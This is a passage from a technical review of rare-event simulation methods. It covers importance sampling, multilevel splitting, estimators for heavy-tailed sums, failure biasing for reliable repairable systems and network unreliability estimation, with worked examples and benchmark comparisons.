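The relative error stays between about 3% and 7% while the probability falls by a factor of more than 10¹². However, the standard errors vary more than expected with so many runs. At n = 20 and ε = 0.03, one estimate had a standard error of 0.4 × 10⁻¹² and its repeat had 0.2 × 10⁻¹², a fourfold difference in variance. A few runs with large weights probably still dominate the sample variance, so a single reported standard error is only a rough measure of the estimate's accuracy.

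Dupuis and colleagues prove that the sampler is nearly efficient for a small fixed ε and logarithmically efficient if ε goes to zero slowly as n increases. If ε is too small for a given n, the boundary zone becomes too thin and the results deteriorate. *Alternative proof and interpretations for a recent state-dependent importance sampling scheme* (De Boer and Scheinhardt, 2007) gives a shorter proof and explains several of the quantities in the method as likelihood ratios.

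### Splitting with badly chosen levels

Multilevel splitting simulates the real system, so it has no likelihood ratios that could become extremely large. *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) shows that splitting can still perform poorly on two queues in series. The method copies runs that reach an intermediate level, but those runs may not be the ones that can go on to fail.

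Suppose that one run in a thousand reaches the intermediate level. Of these, one in 100,000 arrives at a point b, where the chance of failure is 0.1. The rest arrive at a point a, where it is 10⁻⁹. The failure probability is 10⁻³ × (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹), or about 10⁻⁹, and nearly all of it comes from runs through b. A million initial runs produce about a thousand arrivals at the level, and there is a 99% chance that none is at b. In that case, the estimate will approach 10⁻¹², a thousand times too low, as the analyst makes more copies. Glasserman and colleagues call this "apparent bias", because the estimator is unbiased in theory but almost always looks biased in practice.

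They tested splitting on the event that both queues are long at the same time, using the same event with shorter queues as the intermediate levels. Each simulation ran for 16 hours and about 12 billion transitions, and they again solved linear equations to get the exact answers. In one case, the likely route to failure is for the first queue to grow beyond its target length and then drain into the second. This route doesn't pass through the likely entry points of the intermediate levels, and for one of the rarer events the estimate was five orders of magnitude too low.

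In the other case, they chose the rates so that both queues grow together, in line with the levels. The estimates were much better, but the error still increased as the event became rarer, and the 99% confidence interval for one rare event was far from the exact value. They also showed numerically that splitting cannot be logarithmically efficient here, even with suitable levels and the right number of copies. Levels that follow the most likely path are therefore necessary but not sufficient for efficiency.

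Splitting works well when an event becomes rare along essentially one dimension. On simpler models of that kind, Glasserman and colleagues had obtained relative errors below 20% in less than ten minutes on the same computer. The steel rod is also such a model, because its margin alone determines how close it is to failure. With two queues, a total of ten customers can be a common state or a rare one, depending on how they are divided between the queues.

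### Larger networks and other targets

Dupuis and colleagues extend their sampler to any number of queues in series, to separate buffers for each queue, and to a network in which some customers return for more service. Exact answers become harder to compute as networks grow. With n = 20, three queues have 1,771 states, few enough to solve easily, but ten queues have about 30 million.

Buijsrogge, de Boer and Scheinhardt (2019), in *Importance sampling for non-Markovian tandem queues using subsolutions*, allow general distributions for the times between arrivals and the service times. They prove that their state-dependent sampler is efficient, subject to a mild conjecture. When these times are not exponential, the queue lengths don't fully describe the system, because the chance that a service ends soon depends on how long it has already lasted. The small linear system therefore no longer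 applies, and computing a reference probability requires a finer numerical model or a long simulation.

Two queues in series are also the main example in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025), which combines importance sampling with machine learning. Its target is the long-run probability that the network holds too many customers, rather than the probability of overflow before emptying, so its results are not comparable with the figures above. The long-run probability has the advantage of an exact formula. With an unlimited buffer, ρ₁ = λ/μ₁ and ρ₂ = λ/μ₂, the probability of finding at least n customers is

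[(1 − ρ₁)ρ₂ⁿ⁺¹ − (1 − ρ₂)ρ₁ⁿ⁺¹] / (ρ₂ − ρ₁)

when the service rates differ. For λ = 0.1, μ₁ = 0.5, μ₂ = 0.4 and n = 20, this gives 3.6 × 10⁻¹². For equal service rates it becomes ρⁿ(1 + n(1 − ρ)), or 1.4 × 10⁻¹² with the rates used by Dupuis and colleagues. The 2025 paper assumes that the second server is strictly slower than the first, which excludes the equal rates at which the fixed swap fails. A tester can still approach that case by making μ₁ and μ₂ nearly equal, and the formula provides the reference probability at every step.

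## Why do sums of heavy-tailed variables defeat methods built for light tails?

The rod's normal load and the queues' exponential service times have light tails, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows. Insurance claims and the sizes of data transfers often have heavy tails instead. A positive variable X has a heavy tail if the average of exp(θX) is infinite for every θ > 0, however small. Write F̄(x) for the probability that X exceeds x. Three families supply most of the test problems:

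- Pareto: F̄(x) = (1 + x)^−α
- Weibull with 0 < β < 1: F̄(x) = exp(−x^β)
- Lognormal: X = exp(σU), with U standard normal

The standard problem is to estimate P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) for independent terms from one of these distributions, so g is x minus the sum. According to Asmussen and Kroese, in *Improved Algorithms for Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails* (2006), the probabilities that matter are around 10⁻² in insurance and finance, but can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ in telecommunications. (The worked figures below are the author's own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

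### One big jump

In one example, failure occurs when the sum of ten Pareto terms with α = 1.5 exceeds 1,000. Each term has mean 2, so the sum is normally around 20 or less.

The simplest way for this to happen is for one term to exceed 1,000 alone. Each term does so with probability 1001^−1.5 = 3.16 × 10⁻⁵, and two rarely do so together, so the probability that at least one does is almost exactly ten times that. This gives the approximation

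P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ nF̄(x)

or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ here. It leaves out sums that pass 1,000 without any single term doing so. Those are uncommon, and including them raises the probability only to 3.24 × 10⁻⁴, so a single term exceeds 1,000 in about 97% of failures. Distributions for which the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as x grows are called subexponential, and all three families above qualify.

The sum of ten exponential terms with the same mean exceeds 49 about as rarely as the Pareto sum exceeds 1,000. When it does, the terms average about 4.9 instead of 2, and the largest accounts for only 29% of the total on average. With light tails, a large sum comes from moderate increases in many terms, rather than from one enormous term among ordinary ones, as with heavy tails.

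### Tilting, design points and levels

The standard importance sampler for light-tailed sums is exponential tilting. It multiplies each term's density f(x) by exp(θx), which makes large values more common, and divides by the average of exp(θX) to keep the result a density. The analyst chooses θ so that the average sum equals the threshold. For the exponential terms above, this raises each mean from 2 to 4.9, which is how the terms behave when the sum is large. Shifting the means of the rod's strength and load was also an exponential tilt. *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (2017) proves that tilting is logarithmically efficient for a broad class of light-tailed sums.

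For a heavy-tailed variable X, the average of exp(θX) is by definition infinite for every θ > 0, so there is no tilted density to sample from. The factor exp(θx) eventually outgrows any power of x, and also exp(x^β) when β is below 1. Even if tilting were possible, it would be the wrong approach because it would raise all ten terms a little.

FORM also has trouble with this problem. After the inputs are transformed to standard normal variables, a term exceeds 1,000 when its input exceeds 4.0. The failure region is close to a union of ten half-spaces, each at distance 4.0 from the origin. A search that reaches one of them gives an estimate of Φ(−4.0) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the true value. But the ten inputs are interchangeable, so a search that starts at the origin moves them all equally. If it converges, it stops where every term is 100, at distance 9.8 from the origin, and the estimate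 is 6 × 10⁻²³.

Splitting helps little if it is based on the running total as the terms arrive. Suppose the simulation copies every run whose total passes 100, and one run reaches 150 on its fifth term. The other five terms still have to add 850, which has a probability of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Starting from zero, five terms would reach 1,000 with a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The run is hardly closer to failure, so copying it is mostly wasted effort. Runs that fail usually pass 100 and 1,000 in the same step, before the simulation can make any copies. The same happens in a single-server queue with heavy-tailed service times. Asmussen, Binswanger and Højgaard (2000), in *Rare events simulation for heavy-tailed distributions*, note that the level just before the big jump stays bounded however high the threshold is.

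This objection does not apply to subset simulation, because it changes the terms themselves. For example, it can take ten terms whose largest is 200 and modify that term until it exceeds 1,000. *Exact and efficient simulation of tail probabilities of heavy-tailed infinite series* (2016) lists splitting among the techniques developed for heavy-tailed sums.

### First attempts

Knowing how the event happens suggests several samplers, and Asmussen and colleagues show that the obvious ones fail.

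One importance sampler forces the first term above x and draws the others from their original distribution. Its estimate is biased because it never samples cases where the sum exceeds x but every term is below x. Another sampler draws the first term from a much heavier-tailed distribution and the rest from the original one. It is unbiased, but the probability that one of the other terms is the huge one is still comparable to p. The importance weight is not small in those cases, so the variance shrinks no faster than with crude Monte Carlo.

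A third attempt draws only the first n − 1 terms. If their sum is S, the last term must exceed x − S, so each draw is given the score F̄(x − S). Replacing a random outcome by its conditional probability is called conditional Monte Carlo, and it always reduces the variance. But in the Pareto example, the first nine terms exceed 1,000 by themselves with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Those draws score 1, while typical draws score about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The rare scores of 1 dominate the variance, so the method needs only about 10% fewer draws than crude Monte Carlo.

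Two methods did work. Asmussen and Binswanger proposed the first in 1997. It draws all n terms, discards the largest, and computes the probability of failure given the others. It is logarithmically efficient for regularly varying tails, such as the Pareto tail, which behave like a power of x times a slowly changing factor. They believed it was the first efficient solution to any heavy-tailed rare-event problem.

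The second sampler draws every term from a distribution with an extremely heavy tail, such as one whose draws exceed x with probability 1/ln x for large x. These draws exceed 1,000 about 14% of the time and a million about 7% of the time. The sampler is logarithmically efficient for all three families, but its second moment can contain a factor cⁿ, where c is greater than 1 and n is the number of terms. This factor doesn't affect logarithmic efficiency when n is fixed, but it grows exponentially with n.

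### The Asmussen–Kroese estimator

Asmussen and Kroese start from the fact that each of the n terms is equally likely to be the largest. The failure probability is therefore n times the probability that both the sum exceeds x and the last term is the largest.

Draw only the first n − 1 terms, and let Sₙ₋₁ be their sum and Mₙ₋₁ their maximum. The last term must exceed x − Sₙ₋₁ for the sum to pass x, and must exceed Mₙ₋₁ to be the largest. The conditional probability of both gives the estimator

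Z = nF̄(max(Mₙ₋₁, x − Sₙ₋₁))

If nine Pareto terms add up to 12 and the largest is 5, this estimator gives 10F̄(988) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, close to the right answer. If one of the nine is 1,500, plain conditioning gives 1, but this estimator gives 10F̄(1500) = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Requiring the last term to be the largest removes the values of 1 that ruined plain conditioning.

The score Z never exceeds nF̄(x/n), because the larger of Mₙ₋₁ and x − Sₙ₋₁ is always at least x/n. If Mₙ₋₁ is less than x/n, then Sₙ₋₁ is less than (n − 1)x/n, so x − Sₙ₋₁ is more than x/n. E[Z²]/p² is therefore at most about F̄(x/n)/F̄(x). For a Pareto tail this ratio tends to n^α as x grows, or 32 in the example, so the estimator has bounded relative error. Asmussen and Kroese prove this for all regularly varying tails, and describe their estimator as apparently the first for heavy tails with this property.

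The bound is loose. In the example, a single draw has a relative error of about 6%, so around 30 draws give a 1% error, whereas crude Monte Carlo would need 31 million.

For Weibull tails, the ratio F̄(x/n)/F̄(x) grows without limit, and efficiency depends on β. The main danger is a draw in which one of the first n − 1 terms is near x/2, so the last term also needs to be only about x/2. Such draws have a probability of roughly exp(−(x/2)^β) and a squared score of roughly exp(−2(x/2)^β), so they contribute about exp(−3(x/2)^β) to the second moment. The second moment must not exceed p², which is about exp(−2x^β). This requires 3/2^β ≥ 2, so β can be at most log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.585. Asmussen and Kroese prove logarithmic efficiency below this value for any fixed n, and state that the condition is necessary.

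*Improving the Asmussen–Kroese-Type Simulation Estimators* (Ghamami and Ross, 2012) further reduces the method's variance for nonnegative terms. *Efficient simulation of tail probabilities for sums of log-elliptical risks* (2014) adapts the method to dependent terms of lognormal type, with a relative error that vanishes as the threshold rises.

### The 2006 comparison

Asmussen and Kroese tested their estimator on the waiting time in a single-server queue with random arrivals. The long-run waiting time has the same distribution as a sum of N independent terms (the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula), where P(N = n) = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2, … and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. Each term has density P(U > y)/E[U], where U is a service time.

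They chose thresholds at which the asymptotic formula, ρF̄(x)/(1 − ρ), gave 10⁻², 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹¹, and ran each method ten million times. The table gives the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the estimate, for Pareto terms with α = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5. The last row comes from an earlier version of the paper, Asmussen and Kroese (2004).

| Method | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
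| Asmussen–Kroese estimator | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Discard the largest term | 0.201 | 0.149 |
| Heavier tail for the last term only, counted if it is the largest | 0.302 | 0.446 |
| Heavier tail beyond a cut-off, for every term | 0.514 | 0.854 |
| Heavier Pareto tail for every term | 1.474 | 4.620 |

Nearly all of the remaining 0.044% error comes from variation in N, the random number of terms. This variation alone is enough to produce an error of that size. When Asmussen and Kroese corrected for it with a control variate, the error at 10⁻⁵ fell to 0.001%.

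The results for Weibull terms were almost as good at β = 0.25, but worsened as β rose. At β = 0.75 and ρ = 0.75, the half-width for the smallest probability was 44% of the estimate even after ten million draws. The importance samplers did worse, with half-widths between 71% and 193%. The estimator therefore works well only for very heavy tails, which a test on Pareto terms alone would not show.

### When the number of terms has no limit

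In the fixed-n problem, a sampler can draw every term from the same altered distribution and still be efficient. Bassamboo, Juneja and Zeevi prove in *On the Efficiency Loss of State-independent Importance Sampling* that no such sampler is efficient for two related problems with polynomial-like tails. One is a random walk (a running total of independent steps) that drifts downwards and fails if it exceeds u before going below zero. The other is a single-server queue that fails if its length exceeds u before it empties.

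A sampler that ignores the walk's current state has to make huge jumps more likely at every step, which makes ordinary steps slightly less likely. Each ordinary step then multiplies the walk's weight by slightly more than 1 on average. Some walks take very many ordinary steps before the big jump, so their weights grow exponentially, much as boundary steps inflated the weights for the two queues in series.

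The theorem also limits how efficient such a sampler can be. If the upper tail falls like u^−α and the lower tail is no heavier, the limit of ln E[Z²]/ln p is at most 2 − 1/(1 + α), whereas logarithmic efficiency requires 2. With α = 1.5 this bound is 1.6, so the number of draws grows at least roughly like p^−0.4. At that rate, reducing p from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ requires about 40 times as many draws, compared with 10,000 times for crude Monte Carlo.

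The remedy is to let the sampler depend on the current total. For sums with a fixed number of terms, Dupuis, Leder and Wang (2007) mix two distributions at each step. With a chosen probability, the next term is conditioned to exceed a fixed fraction, slightly below one, of the amount still needed to reach the threshold. Otherwise, it comes from the original distribution. After one such large term, the remaining terms are of ordinary size.

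*Efficient Rare-event Simulation for the Maximum of Heavy-tailed Random Walks* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2006; journal version 2008) solves the problem for the maximum of a random walk over unlimited time. Its sampler has bounded relative error for both light and heavy tails, and in the light-tailed case it becomes the classical exponential tilt. The proof bounds the second moment with a function like V for the tandem queue.

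Bassamboo and colleagues also tested a state-dependent sampler on a queue with Pareto service times, using an asymptotic formula to approximate the ideal sampling distribution. They could check its estimates against exact answers from linear equations, as with the tandem queue, because the queue length after each departure is a whole number. With α = 2, ρ = 0.5 and u = 1,000, half a million runs gave an estimate of 2.25 × 10⁻⁷ with a confidence interval of ±0.015%.

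However, the exact answer lay outside the 95% confidence interval in three of the 18 cases, when about one would be expected. All three had the lower threshold, u = 100, and relatively light tails (α = 9 or 19). The asymptotic formula is less accurate in those cases, so the sampler built on it has a larger variance and probably a less reliable error bar.

### Where the reference values come from

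Heavy-tailed sums make good benchmarks because their failure probabilities can be calculated accurately with little computation. The terms are independent, so one numerical convolution gives the distribution of a sum of two. Ten terms need only four convolutions, which give the sums of two, four, eight and then ten terms. Each convolution is one-dimensional, however many terms there are. Rounding every term down to the numerical grid gives a lower bound on the failure probability and rounding up gives an upper bound, so the error in the reference value is no larger than the gap between them.

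The quickest way to do a convolution, the fast Fourier transform, has one pitfall. Its rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶ in absolute terms, so it can't be trusted for probabilities near or below that. Direct summation is slower but adds only positive numbers, so it keeps its relative accuracy. For the single-server queue, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula leads to an equation for the waiting time W that can be solved numerically from small x upwards:

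P(W > x) = ρF̄(x) + ρ ∫₀ˣ f(y) P(W > x − y) dy

The asymptotic formula itself is usually not accurate enough to serve as a reference. Asmussen and colleagues call such approximations "notoriously mostly imprecise", and the estimates from the 2006 comparison show how much depends on the distribution. These are the results for ρ = 0.75:

| Asymptotic formula | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Weibull, β = 0.25 | Weibull, β = 0.5 | Weibull, β = 0.75 |
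|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 3.1 × 10⁻² | 9.7 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last two columns appear to be swapped in the printed paper, so their order is reversed here. For the bottom row, a hand calculation gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for β = 0.5 and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for β = 0.75, but the paper prints each value under the other heading.

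For β = 0.75, the formula is 26,000 times too low in the bottom row, and its relative error is still growing. At these thresholds, the sum is usually large because many terms are moderately large, as it would be with light tails. By a rough calculation, a single jump becomes the more likely cause only when the probability is below about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Lognormal variables can be even more deceptive. For sums of ten terms:

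| Terms | Threshold x | nF̄(x) | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1,000 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.24 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.25 | 15 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ |

With σ = 0.25, each term typically varies by about 25%, as many structural loads do. The sum reaches 15 when the terms average 1.5 instead of their usual 1.03, which is far more likely than a single term near 15. The approximation is too low by twenty orders of magnitude, even though the distribution is heavy-tailed and the formula is correct in the limit. A heavy-tailed distribution doesn't guarantee that failures at the chosen threshold come from one big jump, so anyone testing how a method handles such failures has to check that they do.

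## What do repairable systems and networks with rare component failures test?

A heavy-tailed sum usually fails because of one enormous input. Repairable systems usually fail because ordinary breakdowns overlap, when a second or third component breaks before the first is back in service. Goyal, Shahabuddin and colleagues (1989), in *A Unified Framework for Simulating Markovian Models of Highly Dependable Systems*, give air traffic control and transaction processing as examples of systems that need such an analysis. (The worked figures in this section are the author's own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

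If the times to breakdown and repair are exponentially distributed, the system is a Markov chain, like the two queues in series. Theorists write each component's failure rate as a constant times a power of a small number ε, keep the repair rates fixed, and let ε go to zero. They call this a highly reliable Markovian system. The usual failure event is that the system starts with every component working and fails before it returns to that state. The limit-state function is 0 if this happens and 1 otherwise.

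Suppose that a storage system has one controller and three disks. The controller fails at rate ε² per hour and each disk at rate ε. One technician repairs one disk at a time, taking an hour on average. The system fails if the controller fails or if all three disks are broken at once. Let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities of system failure before full recovery when one or two disks are broken. Linear equations again give the exact answer:

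p = (ε² + 3εh₁) / (3ε + ε²)

h₁ = (ε² + 2εh₂) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

h₂ = (ε² + ε + h₁) / (1 + ε + ε²)

For ε = 10⁻³, the failure probability p is 3.36 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of it comes from the controller failing before any other component, which has probability ε/3. The loss of all three disks adds only about 2ε², or 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Engineers want p mainly to calculate the mean time to failure. A cycle ends when the system fails or is fully working again, and it lasts 334 hours on average. Dividing this average by p gives a mean time to failure of about 994,000 hours, or 113 years.

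### Simple and balanced failure biasing

In crude Monte Carlo, nearly every cycle consists of one disk failure and its repair. Heidelberger, Nicola and Shahabuddin credit Lewis and Böhm (1984) with the standard remedy, an importance sampler called failure biasing. Whenever a repair is possible, the sampler makes the next event a failure with a fixed probability, often one half. Simple failure biasing leaves the relative probabilities of the different failures unchanged. No repair is possible when everything works, so the first failure keeps its original probabilities.

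This is very effective for the three disks alone. All three disks now fail in succession in about a quarter of the draws, and each of those draws has a weight of 8ε². Reaching a 10% relative error takes 300 draws, compared with 50 million for crude Monte Carlo.

With the controller added, the method is no better than crude Monte Carlo. The controller still fails first in only one draw in 3,000, and each such draw has a weight of 1. These draws alone contribute ε/3 to the second moment, while p² is about ε²/9, so the relative error of one draw is about √(3/ε), which grows like ε^−½ as ε shrinks.

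In 72% of runs of 1,000 draws, the controller never fails first. The estimate is then usually about 2 × 10⁻⁶, with a reported error of 5 or 6%, although the true value is 170 times higher. An engineer would conclude that the system lasts 19,000 years on average instead of 113. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the controller never fails first in 99.7% of runs of this size.

Balanced failure biasing gives every possible type of failure the same probability, including when all components are working. The controller then fails first in half of the draws, each with a weight of 2ε/3, so the relative error is bounded.

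| Draws for 10% relative error | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 297,000 | 30 million |
| Simple failure biasing | 295,000 | 30 million |
| Balanced failure biasing | about 100 | about 100 |

Suppose p is of order εʳ, and the sampler draws a path to failure with probability of order εᵇ when the path's real probability is of order εᵃ. The path then contributes a term of order ε²ᵃ⁻ᵇ to the estimator's second moment. Bounded relative error requires this term to be at most of order p², so b can be at most 2(a − r). The most likely paths have a = r, so their sampling probability must stay of order 1 as ε falls. Simple biasing violates this condition because the controller's path has a = r = 1 but b = 1. A path one order less likely than the most likely paths can have b as high as 2, so the sampler can draw it much less often.

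In *General conditions for bounded relative error in simulations* (1996), Marvin Nakayama established a necessary condition for any importance sampler to have bounded relative error on these systems. He also established a necessary and sufficient condition for a class of samplers that included every failure biasing method existing at the time.

Shahabuddin (1994) proved that balanced biasing has bounded relative error in *Importance Sampling for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems*. Nicola, Shahabuddin and Nakayama (2001) point out in *Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems* that in earlier asymptotic work, all components had failure rates of the same order. Simple biasing has bounded relative error under that assumption, so a benchmark that shares it would not reveal simple biasing's main weakness.

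### A computing system with two sets of rates

Goyal and colleagues tested both kinds of biasing on a model of a computer, in a report whose journal version appeared in 1992. The computer has two sets of processors, two sets of two controllers, and six clusters of four disks. It fails if all the processors or all the controllers in one set are down, or if two disks in the same cluster are down. One technician repairs broken units in random order, and a failing processor has a 1% chance of causing a processor in the other set to fail.

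In the balanced version, each set has two processors, and all components have similar failure rates. The unbalanced version has four processors per set and doubles the processor failure rate to one per 1,000 hours, while the other components fail a tenth as often as in the balanced version. Processors then cause most component failures but hardly any system failures, because all four in a set would have to be down at the same time.

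The unbalanced model has close to a million states, too many for an exact solution at the time, so the reference values came from very tight numerical bounds. Each simulation of this model ran for about a million events:

| Method, unbalanced system | Mean time to failure (hours) | Half-width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reference | 2.19 × 10⁷ | – |
| Crude Monte Carlo | 4.70 × 10⁷ | 164.5% |
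| Simple failure biasing | 2.23 × 10⁷ | 43.7% |
| Balanced failure biasing | 2.18 × 10⁷ | 2.3% |

The crude Monte Carlo result apparently comes from a single observed failure, because one failure gives a relative error of 100% and so a half-width of 164.5%. Simple biasing would need about 360 times as many events to match balanced biasing. The shortest route to system failure is the failure of two controllers in one set or two disks in one cluster. Simple biasing takes that route in roughly one cycle in 5,000, and balanced biasing in roughly one in 25.

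On the balanced system the half-widths were 25.7%, 7.0% and 5.7%, so the choice between the two kinds of biasing hardly mattered. A third method did better there, with a half-width of 2.5%. It favors failures of component types that already have a broken unit, which pushes the system towards running out of spares.

Because Goyal and colleagues knew the true unavailability, the long-run share of time that the system is down, they could also check their confidence intervals. They repeated simulations of the balanced system and counted how many of the 90% intervals contained the true value. With crude Monte Carlo and short runs, 46% of the intervals did not contain it, all from runs with no failures. The third method, which estimates the numerator and denominator of the unavailability in separate simulations, did well in shorter runs, but only 81% of its intervals contained the true value in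 the longest runs. Switching to another random number generator raised this to 85%, still significantly below 90%. They could not find the cause, but suggested that the sampler might be missing less likely ways to fail, which begin to matter only at high precision.

### Where balanced biasing fails

Balanced biasing works when components are very reliable and the system has few spares. Nicola and colleagues describe a test of the opposite case, a network with many alternative routes between two nodes. Its components fail every 13 to 40 hours and take between half an hour and an hour to repair. Balanced biasing did worse than crude Monte Carlo at estimating the unavailability. The theorem guarantees that the relative error stays bounded as ε goes to zero, but the bound can be very high, and these failure rates are far from the limit. The system fails only after many component failures, so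 the weight of each draw is a product of many likelihood ratios, and much of the sampling effort goes to links that don't matter.

Balanced likelihood ratio methods address this problem by storing the factor that each failure contributes to the weight and choosing the repair probabilities so that a later repair cancels it. The weight of a cycle then never exceeds 1, so the variance can't be higher than with crude Monte Carlo.

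The computing time per run also matters. *Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) compares several methods, each run for about two minutes, on a fault-tolerant database with an unavailability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Crude Monte Carlo completed 32 million runs and had a 95% confidence half-width of 8.1%. Balanced biasing completed only 27,000 runs, partly because biased cycles last longer, and had a half-width of 14.9%. It was about 350 times as efficient per run but only about a third as efficient per second, so a benchmark that reports only the number of runs would rank the two methods in the wrong order for this implementation.

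Shahabuddin's proof also assumes that a repair is possible whenever something is broken. Reijsbergen and colleagues built a counterexample with two types of component. Type 1 has five components, and their repair doesn't start until two are broken. Type 2 has two components, and the system fails if both are broken. While one broken type 1 component waits for repair, type 2 components can break and be repaired many times. Each time one breaks, there is a chance of about ε that the other breaks before the repair is finished.

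With a type 1 failure rate of ε/50, only about one cycle in 51 begins with a type 1 failure, but about 50 type 2 failures then occur before the next type 1 failure. Cycles that begin this way account for half of the total failure probability of 1.96ε. Balanced biasing gives each type 2 failure and its repair a combined probability of only 1/4, although this sequence is almost certain in the real system. A simulated cycle therefore practically never contains dozens of these sequences.

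With 10,000 draws at ε = 10⁻⁷, balanced biasing gave an estimate of 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ with a half-width of 7%, but the correct value is 1.96 × 10⁻⁷. In a harder variant, where the second failure of type 1 has a rate of ε², its estimate was too low by a factor of 12,000 at ε = 10⁻⁵. A modified form of biasing designed for such repeated loops still gave an estimate that was too low by a factor of 137.

Their own method, Path-ZVA, first searches numerically for the most likely paths to failure and replaces any loops with their total effect. It then samples each step with a probability proportional to its real probability times the approximate chance of failure from the next state. If that chance were exact, the variance would be zero. For the type 1 and type 2 system at ε = 10⁻⁷, the better of its two versions gave 1.961 × 10⁻⁷ with a half-width below 0.01%.

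Exact solutions are still better where possible. Reijsbergen and colleagues also studied a distributed database with one set of two processors, two sets of two controllers and six clusters of six disks. It fails when four disks in a cluster are down, so the model has 3³ × 5⁶ = 421,875 states. The numerical solver PRISM typically found the database's failure probability within a second, faster than any simulation. If a single technician repairs components in the order in which they broke, the model must record that order, and the number of states rises to 2.1 billion. Path-ZVA needed to examine only about 5,000 of these, but there was no longer an exact answer to check its results against.

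### When does a network come apart?

In a network reliability problem, each link of a graph fails independently with probability q. The network's unreliability is the probability that chosen nodes are no longer connected. The problem doesn't involve repairs or time. The inputs are discrete, as they are for a language model, and the limit-state function is 1 if the nodes are connected and 0 if they aren't, so it has no gradient for FORM to use.

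Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the unreliability exactly is #P-hard, according to *Beyond the Quadratic Time Barrier for Network Unreliability* (2023). This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm does this in a reasonable time for all large graphs, but small graphs are manageable. A graph with m links has only 2ᵐ combinations of working and failed links, so a computer can check them all and count Cₖ, the number of sets of k failed links that disconnect the chosen nodes. The unreliability is then

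u(q) = Σ Cₖ qᵏ (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

The counts don't depend on q, so one enumeration gives the exact answer for every link failure probability. A tester can make failure as rare as desired without repeating the enumeration.

*Reliability Estimation for Networks with Minimal Flow Demand and Random Link Capacities* (2018) describes the dodecahedron as a standard benchmark. It has 20 nodes and 30 links, with three links at each node. An ordinary computer can enumerate all 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of working and failed links.

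For two nodes that are not neighbours, the leading terms can be found by hand. No set of two links separates them, and only two sets of three do, namely the three links at either node. Of the sets of four links, 54 contain one of those sets plus one other link. Another six isolate one of the two nodes together with a neighbour. With C₃ = 2 and C₄ = 60, the formula gives

u(q) ≈ 2q³ + 6q⁴

At q = 10⁻³ this is 2.006 × 10⁻⁹, so crude Monte Carlo would need 50 billion draws for a 10% error.

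Redundancy can make failure rare even when the links are unreliable. *Splitting in Source–Terminal Network Reliability Estimation* lists eight benchmark networks, including the dodecahedron, the 1972 Arpanet and the complete graph with ten nodes. Every node of the complete graph has nine links, so two nodes lose contact with a probability of about 2q⁹, which at q = 0.1 is also 2 × 10⁻⁹.

### Permutation Monte Carlo, splitting and zero-variance sampling

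Permutation Monte Carlo turns the fixed network into a process in time. All links start broken and return to service at independent exponential times with rate −ln q. Each link is still broken at time 1 with probability exp(ln q) = q, so the network at time 1 has exactly the required distribution. The method samples only the order in which the links return. It then calculates the probability, given that order, that too few links have returned by time 1 to connect the chosen nodes.

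On the dodecahedron, the estimate depends mainly on draws in which the last three links to return are the three at one of the two nodes. Two of the 4,060 possible sets of three links qualify, so such a draw has probability 2/4,060. Its score is the probability that at least three links are still broken at time 1, about 4,060q³. Other orders have scores of order q⁴ or less. The average is therefore 2q³, as it should be, and reaching a 10% error takes about 200,000 draws for any small q.

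The relative error is bounded, but the bound depends on the graph. For the complete graph at q = 0.1, the same calculation gives 190 million draws, because a random order rarely leaves all nine links of one node until near the end. An improved version, called the turnip, ignores links between nodes that are already connected, so it spends less effort on irrelevant orders.

*Static Network Reliability Estimation via Generalized Splitting* (2013) applies splitting to the network. The link return times also provide the levels. The later the chosen nodes become connected, the closer a draw is to failure, which occurs if they are still disconnected at time 1. Each level requires the nodes to be disconnected at a later time than the level before.

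| Draws for 10% relative error | Dodecahedron, q = 10⁻³ | Complete graph, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Permutation Monte Carlo | 200,000 | 190 million |
| Splitting, independent draws, levels of one tenth | 68,000 | 68,000 |

As with the rod, the splitting figures are optimistic. They also grow slowly as q falls, while the permutation method's figure stays at 200,000, so the permutation method performs better on the dodecahedron once q is small enough. The 2013 paper reports large examples in which splitting performs much better than earlier methods.

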